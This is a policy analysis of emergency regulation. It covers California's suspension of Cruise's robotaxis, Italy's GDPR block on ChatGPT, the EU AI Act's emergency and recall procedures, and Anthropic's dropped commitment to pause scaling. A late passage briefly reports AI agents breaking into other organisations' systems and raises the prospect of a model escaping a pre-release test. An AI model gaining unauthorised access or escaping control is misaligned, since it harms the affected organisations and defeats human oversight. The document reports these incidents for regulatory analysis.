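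Cruise needed permission from two state agencies. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city had asked for safety requirements before any expansion, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that had its siren and lights on. InsideEVs reported that the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet and that Cruise agreed.

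### The collision and what officials saw

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then started again with her underneath and drove about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

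The second movement was a safety measure. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some kinds of collision. This is sensible after a minor scrape, but the software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and pulled the car over.

Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that it and GM had hired. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. They found that an engineer had told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., and that more than 100 employees knew of it before Cruise briefed officials later that day. The staff giving the briefings planned to play a 45-second video and answer any questions. In three meetings, including the one with the DMV, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of the video clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned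 the dragging. That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, who noticed at once that the car had moved again.

DMV officials remember the meeting differently. They wrote in the suspension order that the footage they saw ended when the car first stopped. A forensic search of Cruise's systems did not establish which version its staff had played, and Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators. But both sides agree that Cruise's staff did not tell the DMV that the car had dragged the woman.

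The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency. On 10 October it asked Cruise for complete footage by the next day. On 13 October Cruise showed officials a different, nine-minute video without the camera angles that best showed the dragging. The officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision and 11 days after it received the video.

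### Four grounds, mostly standards

The California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits but not its permit for testing with a safety driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cited four provisions.

| Permit | Ground | Rule or standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The vehicles are "not safe for the public's operation" | Standard, because the regulation sets no accident rate or test score |
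| Deployment | The company "misrepresented any information related to safety" | Closer to a rule, because it turns mostly on facts, though somebody must decide whether silence counts |
| Driverless testing | An act or omission makes testing "an unreasonable risk to the public" | Standard |
| Driverless testing | Public safety requires immediate suspension | Standard, but with a fixed consequence: the DMV must suspend if it makes this finding |

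Other grounds for suspension in the California Code of Regulations were plainer rules. For example, if a company's self-driving technology was under an open federal recall, the DMV could immediately suspend the affected vehicles, but no others.

The DMV cited Cruise's omission as grounds for suspending both of its permits. It treated the omission as misrepresentation under the deployment permit and as an unreasonable risk under the testing permit, reasoning in the second case that it could not evaluate the cars properly without the missing facts (California DMV, 2023). A rule against false statements might not have covered a briefing in which everything Cruise's staff said was true. The broader wording covered it, but it left companies less certain about how much they must volunteer.

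### The hearing and the way back

Before suspending a testing permit, the DMV ordinarily had to give 15 days' written notice. An immediate suspension meant that Cruise had to stop before it could contest the decision. Cruise had five days to request a hearing on its deployment permit, and the DMV then had to hold one within 21 days. If Cruise had waited until the fifth day, the suspension could have lasted 26 days before a hearing. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing on its testing permit. Neither request would have paused the suspension.

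The reviewer had little independence from the DMV. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Administrative Procedures for a Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, the DMV's director conducts the hearing or appoints a department officer or employee to do so. This arrangement meets the demand for quick review better than the demand for a separate forum that can overrule the decision-maker.

The DMV told the public little about why it had acted or what Cruise would have to do to be reinstated. Its statement listed the legal grounds but did not describe the accident or the dispute about the video. VentureBeat called the grounds vague and took the details from the suspension order, which the news outlet Vice had obtained. The DMV also said that the suspension had "no set time" and that it had given Cruise the steps for reinstatement, but the statement did not include those steps.

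Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise filed with the Public Utilities Commission in January 2024, described eight requests from the DMV. The DMV wanted an analysis of the accident's cause, evidence that Cruise had tested its changes, updates on safety procedures and training, and an explanation of why Cruise had not shared complete footage at first. It also asked whether the car's second movement showed an unreasonable risk and requested everything Cruise had given federal investigators. In these requests, the DMV specified which subjects Cruise had to cover, but not how safe the cars had to be. The final decision depended on the DMV's "satisfaction", so Cruise could answer all eight requests and still not know whether it would get its permits back.

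### Fines, a recall and GM's withdrawal

On 27 October Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that it would pause driverless operations nationwide. The DMV had no power over Cruise's cars in Texas or Arizona, so pausing there was the company's own decision. On 2 November Cruise filed a recall covering 950 vehicles, with a software change that would have kept the car still on 2 October.

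The financial penalties came later, and all of them concerned what Cruise had reported rather than how its car had driven.

- The Public Utilities Commission had ordered Cruise to explain itself in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). Cruise offered $75,000 in January 2024, and the commission approved a penalty of $112,500 that June.
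- NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

The admission fits poorly with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. The lawyers had blamed poor leadership and a preoccupation with news stories that wrongly held Cruise responsible for the first impact. Their report also contained some contrary evidence, including secondhand accounts that an employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Both findings could be right, because the prosecutors' case concerned the written report to NHTSA rather than the DMV meeting. But an inquiry that Cruise and GM commissioned deserves less weight on intent.

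The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by 10 December 2024, when it announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. GM cited the time and money still needed and growing competition. Before that, as Fortune (2024) reported, GM had replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees. Cruise never resumed driverless service in California. The suspension contributed to this outcome by stopping Cruise's business in its home city, but GM's stated reasons would also have applied to a company in good standing.

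### Separating the danger from the silence

The DMV might not have suspended Cruise if the company's staff had described the dragging on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel thought the suspension resulted directly from Cruise's conduct towards its regulators. The timing supports this, because the DMV had the video on 13 October but let the cars run for another 11 days. That delay is hard to explain if the defect alone made them too dangerous to drive. Cruise also had a software fix ready within days of the suspension.

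Some evidence, though weaker, suggests that danger alone was a sufficient reason for the suspension. The DMV listed the car's behavior first among its grounds, and its officials may have needed the 11 days to understand why the car had moved. Quinn Emanuel did not examine whether Cruise's cars were safe, so its lawyers could not rule out this explanation.

The two also can't be fully separated, because a company's silence affects how dangerous its cars appear. Suppose the DMV starts with a 10% probability that a fleet has a serious defect known to its operator. If the operator discloses 90% of such defects and has reported nothing, the probability falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or about 1.1%. If it discloses only half of them, the same silence leaves a probability of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 5.3%. A regulator whose threshold for action is 3% should leave the first fleet alone and stop the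 second, even though it has seen the same accident record from both. In the same way, Cruise's briefing gave the DMV a reason to doubt the safety of even those cars that had never hit anyone.

### Crash reports as a routine source of evidence

There was no agreed record of the DMV meeting. NHTSA was in a better position because it had a standing order, in force since June 2021, a rule that sets what companies must report about crashes involving automated driving systems and when. In 2023 they had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it and update the report after ten days.

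Cruise still left the car's second movement and the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports, although the order requires details from after the crash as well as before it. Only the 30-day report included them. Cruise had given a paralegal the main responsibility for these reports. The rule did not make Cruise report truthfully, but it made the omission easy to prove, since anyone could compare the written reports with the video. NHTSA and the prosecutors based their penalties on Cruise's reporting to the federal government.

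NHTSA relaxed the order, effective June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, and they do not have to report minor ones that cause less than $1,000 of property damage. The longer deadline gives companies time to establish the facts, but a regulator considering an emergency suspension may have to wait until the fifth day for its first written account.

California has since become less dependent on federal policy. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of deployment rules it adopted in April 2026, requires companies to send the DMV their full federal crash reports on the federal timetable, even if NHTSA abolishes its reporting order. The DMV can also demand video and sensor data. If it believes there may be an imminent hazard, it can set a shorter deadline for reasonably available information, which partly makes up for the slower federal reports.

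### How regulators handled Waymo

Waymo kept operating after Cruise's suspension, and as its fleet grew, it had several incidents that did not clearly justify a full suspension. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at the dark intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service in the city that evening and resumed it the next day. The Public Utilities Commission said it was looking into the matter.

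In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company said it had told NHTSA the same day. NHTSA opened an investigation while the cars stayed on the road. The comparison with Cruise suggests that candor helps, but it can't show how much, because the child's injuries were also far less serious than those in the Cruise crash.

The hardest case arose in Austin, Texas, where in late 2025 the school district counted at least 19 occasions on which Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads near schools while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined this narrow, inexpensive restriction, and the district had no power to impose it. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles by updating their software while they remained in service, but the district recorded more violations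 after the update.

### Restrictions short of a full stop

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new state rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV may now limit a fleet's size, the areas where it drives, and the hours and weather in which it drives, or require a person on board. It can impose such limits immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company can ask the DMV to lift the limits by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV must lift them once it is satisfied.

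In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance instead, which the company must forward to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority. These notices should help the DMV spot a pattern before it has to treat the latest incident as an emergency.

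The rules also allow local emergency officials to close an area to driverless cars. According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. An official at a fire, for example, sends the company an electronic message specifying the area and duration. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official has discretion over the area and duration, while the company must follow a rule with a deadline, so nobody has to argue during the fire about what response would be reasonable.

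The threshold model from the introduction shows the effect of graduated restrictions. Suppose an unnecessary full stop causes a loss of 10, and a real danger left alone causes a loss of 90. An unnecessary restriction causes a loss of 2, but a restriction prevents only half the harm from a real danger. The table gives the expected loss for each choice.

| Probability of danger | Do nothing | Restrict | Full stop | Best choice |
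|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 9.7 | Do nothing |
| 8% | 7.2 | 5.4 | 9.2 | Restrict |
| 12% | 10.8 | 7.2 | 8.8 | Restrict |
| 20% | 18.0 | 10.6 | 8.0 | Full stop |

A regulator that can only do nothing or order a full stop should order the stop only above 10%. If it can also restrict, restriction is best from about 4% to 15%, so the regulator intervenes sooner and orders fewer full stops.

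A restriction's benefit depends on whether it fits the danger. In Austin, keeping driverless cars away from school buses at certain hours could remove most of the risk with little disruption. Cruise's defect could have appeared wherever a person lay in front of a car, so halving its fleet would only have halved the exposure. A safety driver in every car would have dealt with the defect better, but the expense might have ended the driverless business anyway.

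The new powers also leave some old problems unresolved. Misrepresentation is still a ground for immediate suspension. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". A restriction also has no expiry date, whereas an SEC emergency order lapses after ten business days. A company under a mild restriction may therefore wait as long for a decision as one under a full suspension, with less public pressure on the DMV to act quickly.

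Waymo's incidents happened before the rules took effect, so they cannot show whether the new powers work. The closest test is the DMV's request in August 2023 that Cruise halve its fleet, a moderate response to the fire-truck collision. Cruise complied, but less than seven weeks later, one of the cars still on the road dragged a woman 20 feet. A regulator that restricts a fleet in effect approves the cars it leaves running, and after an accident with one of them, a second partial measure will be much harder to defend.

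## Italy's block on ChatGPT and the EU AI Act's emergency procedures

California could stop Cruise's driverless cars because it had issued the permits. Italy requires no permit to offer a chatbot, so when Italian officials decided to stop ChatGPT in March 2023, they had to use privacy law. Their agency, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The EU has since passed the AI Act, which has its own procedures for dangerous AI systems, most of which would take longer than the Italian order did.

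### The order of 30 March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a software fault exposed information about some ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payments. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately, and the Garante opened an investigation, according to its press release (reproduced in VareseNews, 2023).

Besides the breach, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected and had no legal basis for collecting the data to train its models. It repeated these complaints in the later fining decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), along with two others: ChatGPT gave some false information about people, and it did not check its users' ages, although OpenAI meant the service for people over 13.

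The order rested on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which allows an authority to limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The Garante's president issued it alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases, and the board ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order applied as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to reply. Like Cruise, OpenAI therefore had to comply before contesting the order.

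Within days, the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that the order did not explain why the president could not wait for his colleagues (message quoted on a mailing list by Benedetto, 2023). His doubt is reasonable, because OpenAI had already fixed the fault, and ChatGPT had been online for four months with the other alleged defects. Waiting also had risks, because the number of users was growing fast, some were children, and every conversation gave OpenAI more data.

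OpenAI complied by blocking access from Italy, which stopped it from collecting new conversations from most Italian users. But OpenAI had already trained its models on data about Italians, and people in other countries could still ask ChatGPT about them. The block therefore addressed only part of the Garante's complaint.

### The conditions for lifting the block

On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do. In Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, a press release, it promised to suspend the block if the company met its demands by 30 April, though some of them had later deadlines. OpenAI had to:

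- publish a notice explaining how ChatGPT uses personal data and what rights people have;
- justify its training by consent or by "legitimate interest", a ground that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people;
- let people object to the use of their data and have false information corrected or deleted, even if they had never used ChatGPT;
- ask users for their age at once, and submit a plan by 31 May for a stronger age check to start by 30 September;
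- run an information campaign in Italy's main media by 15 May.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order and 17 days after the list. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave Europeans a new form to opt out of having their data used in training.

The published list probably helped, because OpenAI could compare its website with specific tasks, whereas Cruise had to satisfy the California DMV without knowing how safe its cars had to be. But most of the tasks were easy. The Garante let the service resume without deciding whether OpenAI's training was lawful, which had been its most serious complaint, and the models behind the service were the same as before.

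The deadline for the information campaign was 17 days after ChatGPT's return, when the Garante had already given up its strongest means of pressure. The Garante later accused OpenAI of never running the campaign.

### A fine that did not survive

The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges in January 2024. On 2 November it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. It annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 in a reasoned first-instance judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

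The court decided only that the Garante was the wrong authority. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles data across several EU countries answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act within its own territory. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The court held that the Garante should then have sent the pending case to Ireland.

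The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The judge rejected this for two main reasons. First, a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, lets a case move to a new lead authority at any time before a final decision. Second, the Garante's distinction would have required a court to examine the nature of each violation before knowing which authority was entitled to do so.

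According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed that the court never considered whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The judgment concerned the fine, so it did not test the March 2023 order either. The Garante had taken ten days to switch off ChatGPT in Italy, but three years later no court had ruled on its reasons. Those reasons had also become harder for outsiders to access, because the Garante had removed the fining decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

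### Three months to act alone

The court mentioned an exception to the one-stop shop that now matters more than it did in 2023. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, a national authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights may act without waiting for the lead authority. The measure applies only in the authority's own country and must have an end date within three months. The authority must send its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the European Data Protection Board and the European Commission.

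If the authority thinks a final measure is urgently needed, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. The Board then has two weeks to decide, by simple majority. Norway's authority used this procedure against Meta in 2023. It banned some of the company's targeted advertising for three months from August, and in late October the Board instructed the Irish authority to impose a ban throughout the European Economic Area.

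Article 66 of the GDPR resembles Ackerman's proposal for emergency powers, in which one person can act at once but needs other people's consent to continue. The Garante did not need Article 66 in March 2023, because OpenAI had no lead authority, and Article 58 sets no maximum length for a ban. To block ChatGPT under the GDPR today, it would probably have to use Article 66 and persuade the Board within three months to let the block continue.

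### DeepSeek and the question of consistency

In January 2025 the Garante faced a similar case with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment whose chatbot had quickly become popular. On 28 January the Garante asked what data the company collected, where it stored them and whether it had used them for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found the answer insufficient and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect.

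The Garante's orders against OpenAI and DeepSeek are broadly consistent. In each case it acted against a foreign company with no lead authority in the EU, immediately limited data processing and opened an investigation. It had done much the same to Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023. The procedure had improved in one respect, because DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, could answer questions before the order.

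The outcomes differed because OpenAI accepted the Garante's authority and DeepSeek denied it. Setting conditions for lifting a block works only if the company is willing to meet them. DeepSeek had also published its model for anyone to download, so an order against the company could not stop Italians from running copies on their own computers.

Consistency is harder to judge across the whole market. Other developers had also trained models on personal data from the internet, and the Garante did not block them all. For tools that make fake images or voices of real people, it took the milder step of warning users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff (Garante Privacy, 2026). It may have had good reasons for the difference, but it had published no threshold that would have let a company predict its response.

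### What the block cost Italian programmers

The sudden block let economists measure what people lose when an AI service disappears. For *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky collected hourly data on more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. They measured the users' output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that its developer publishes for others to use.

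Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the change in Italian output after the block with the change in the other countries, a method known as difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the block, Italian output would have followed the same path as output elsewhere. The hourly patterns of the two groups were very similar on the working days before the block, which supports the assumption.

Italian output fell by about 50% on the first two working days of the block and then recovered. The block had almost no effect on activities for which ChatGPT is little help, such as adding a member to a project, so a general disruption, such as an early start to the Easter holiday, is a less likely explanation.

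The recovery may have come partly from people getting around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Google searches and the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. They found a significant increase in Italy's use of tools for bypassing censorship, compared with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match Italy's earlier pattern.

If output fell by half for two days, the average developer lost about one working day during the four-week block. The block also did less good, because Italians who disguised their location kept giving OpenAI their data. In the threshold model from the introduction, danger must be roughly twice as likely to justify a shutdown that prevents only half the harm. An authority that expects people to evade its order should take this into account, though evasion also reduces the losses from a false alarm.

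A later paper by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes the loss look less certain. Using daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, they found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first result suggests that ChatGPT was slowing some beginners down.

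The two papers also share some limits. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout, so the papers cannot show what would happen if all such tools disappeared. Releases and other activity on GitHub are only part of a programmer's work. In spring 2023 people had used ChatGPT for only a few months, and an organisation that has since built its daily work around a model might need much longer than two days to recover.

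### The AI Act's procedure for dangerous systems

The AI Act distinguishes a model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, from an AI system, which is a product that people use. High-risk systems, including many used for hiring, education, credit, policing or emergency calls, must meet requirements including accuracy and human oversight. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes in a marked-up text.

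Articles 79 to 81 of the AI Act deal with systems that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. A national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale, must evaluate any system it has "sufficient reason" to think presents such a risk. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures, such as a national ban.

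A ban takes effect before anyone outside the country has reviewed it. Other national authorities and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must take suitable measures. If somebody does, the Commission decides within six months of the original notification whether the ban stands. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the deadline is 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

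Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, a case that rules often miss. The authority must require the company to remove the risk. Compliance is therefore no defence against an emergency measure, which makes the Act more protective but somewhat less predictable.

The procedure also depends on companies reporting what goes wrong. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest permissible date depends on the harm:

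- two days after learning of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or of a widespread infringement;
- ten days after learning of a death;
- 15 days after learning of other serious incidents.

A company may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident. This preserves evidence, but it adds a step before some urgent repairs to dangerous faults.

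### One incident, step by step

Suppose an Italian ambulance service starts using a new system to rank emergency calls by urgency. It does so in mid-December 2027, after the Act's rules for such systems begin to apply. In January the system gives a heart attack a low priority, and the patient dies. The system's provider built it on another company's model, so the Italian authority handles the case. In the table's scenario, the authority finds a violation two weeks after its first measures, and the provider then fails to correct it.

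| Date in 2028 | Step | Time the Act allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The provider learns of the death and suspects its system | – |
| 20 January | Last day for the provider's report | 10 days |
| 27 January | Last day for the authority's first measures | 7 days from the report |
| 10 February | The authority finds that the system breaks the rules | No fixed limit |
| 2 March | Last day for the provider to correct or withdraw the system | 15 working days |
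| 3 March | The authority bans the system in Italy and notifies the others | "Without undue delay" |
| 3 June | Last day for objections from other countries or the Commission | 3 months |
| 3 September | If there is an objection, last day for the Commission's decision | 6 months from notification |

The ban comes 53 days after the provider learned of the death, and a disputed case could take almost eight months. The authority can act sooner if the danger is obvious. The measures due by 27 January come from the EU's general law on product safety checks, which requires authorities to withdraw or recall a product that poses a serious risk if nothing else will remove the risk. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before a decision, but in urgent cases an authority may decide first and hear from the company afterwards.

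So the longest delays in the table apply when the authority considers a danger real but not serious enough for immediate withdrawal. The Act does not define that threshold in advance, and the two weeks before the finding could easily have been two months.

The 2026 amendments took many well-known products out of this national procedure. If the same company develops both a model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, only the Commission's AI Office can now enforce the Act against that company for most such systems. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The Garante blocked ChatGPT ten days after the data breach, so an Italian authority facing a wait of up to four months under the AI Act has a strong reason to use the GDPR's urgency procedure instead if personal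 data are involved.

### General-purpose models

The Commission also supervises general-purpose models. A panel of independent scientists can send it a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must identify the provider and give reasons. The Commission can then ask the provider for documents. After consulting a board of member state representatives, it can also evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary.

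Article 93 contains the strongest powers. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may request a risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The wording does not attach that condition to a recall, which only has to meet the general test of being "necessary and appropriate". It is odd that the harsher measure has the looser test, though the drafters may have wanted to allow a recall when there is no time for an evaluation.

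The scientists may send an alert, and the Commission may evaluate the model and request a recall, but the Act sets almost no deadlines for these steps and no expiry date for a recall. The EU wrote a timetable for high-risk systems but mostly chose discretion for the most capable models. Discretion suits dangers that nobody can describe in advance, but it gives developers little basis for predicting what the Commission will do after an incident.

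The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model.

If a developer ignores a recall, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, all from one model, a 3% fine would equal 15% of its annual EU sales, or about 55 days' worth. A single fine might therefore be smaller than the gain from keeping a popular model on sale for months. The developer would also have to consider further penalties and its customers' reaction.

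### Emergency permission to skip a check

Article 46 also lets authorities loosen the rules in an emergency. A high-risk system must normally pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone uses it. A market surveillance authority may authorise a specific system before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, environmental protection or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authorisation covers one country and lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

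In a very urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system before requesting permission. During a flood, for example, a rescue service could use an untested system to decide which calls to answer first, and request permission during or soon after its use. If permission is refused, the rescue service must stop using the system at once and discard its results.

Under Article 46, the authority may still give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the safety requirements. But the assessment is the usual way to find that out, so the authority has to decide with less evidence than normal. When a rescue service acts first, the system may be in use before anyone has judged whether it meets the requirements. Discarding the results is also a weak remedy if the system has already sent the boats to the wrong street.

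Other countries and the Commission have 15 days to object to a permission, compared with three months for a ban. The short period is sensible insofar as it brings a quick review of an unproven system that people are already using. But the permission becomes final if none of them objects in that time, and the authority can withhold sensitive operational data about police use from the governments reviewing the permission.

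### The first requests under the new powers

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. It first used them later that month to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates this to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates it to 24 August.

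According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned model security, independent testing and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The safety requests followed incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office made the requests after finding the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

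In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission is also building its own secure facilities for testing models, which would make it less dependent on developers for evidence. By mid-October it appears to have requested information but not restricted or recalled any model.

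The Commission may not even have the power to act on these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so if a model escapes from a test before its release, the developer can argue that the Act does not yet apply. The Commission has a better case if the model was already on the market, because the exclusion no longer applies. Yet a laboratory accident with an unreleased model can harm outsiders as much as an accident with a released one.

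### A deadline that moved six days before it fell due

The requirements for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July a new law postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against treating this as a general pause, because other parts of the Act kept their dates. The law also tightened the Act by banning, from December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

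The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready. These standards turn the Act's general requirements into technical specifications, and without them a company could spend heavily on compliance and still not know whether it had done enough. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

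Companies nevertheless had to plan for two possible dates, August 2026 and December 2027, for eight months. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) in November 2025. Negotiators failed to reach an expected agreement the following April because they disagreed about regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). During the negotiations, Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained* (2026) advised firms to prepare for both dates.

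The Commission had proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it found that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the member states kept only the fixed dates, choosing a rule over a trigger that depended on the Commission's judgment. This gives companies a firm date, but the same problem will recur if the standards are late again.

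A postponement rewards companies that did not prepare, which can weaken the next deadline. Suppose that waiting saves a company 20 if lawmakers postpone the rules, because it avoids work that it would have to redo, but costs it 60 in hurried work and fines if the deadline holds. If the probability of postponement is q, the company should wait when 20q > 60(1 − q), or q is above 75%. One well-explained delay may not raise any company's estimate of q that far, but a second could. This is the flood-plain problem from the introduction, in which people act on what they expect lawmakers to do later.

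The law also gives companies a reason to launch early. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to launch a hiring system, for example, and keep selling it under the exemption. If a dangerous fault appears later, the authorities will have to deal with a system that never had to meet the safety requirements.

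## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its dropped promise to pause

The European Union needed a new law to postpone its deadline, but a company that writes its own safety rules can change them with a board decision. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It withdrew that promise in February 2026.

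The policy was an early set of if-then commitments for AI. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that such frameworks later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

### From a capability to a pause

One of the 2023 thresholds concerned autonomy, meaning a model's ability to copy itself, obtain money or computing power, and adapt to obstacles without human help. The commitment had four steps.

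1. **Threshold.** A model with this ability would need the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one level above those Anthropic used at the time.
2. **Evaluation.** Anthropic tested its models on tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. It had to test every three months, and also whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.
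3. **Safeguards.** ASL-3 called for stronger protection against misuse by customers and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.
4. **Pause.** If Anthropic could not put these safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

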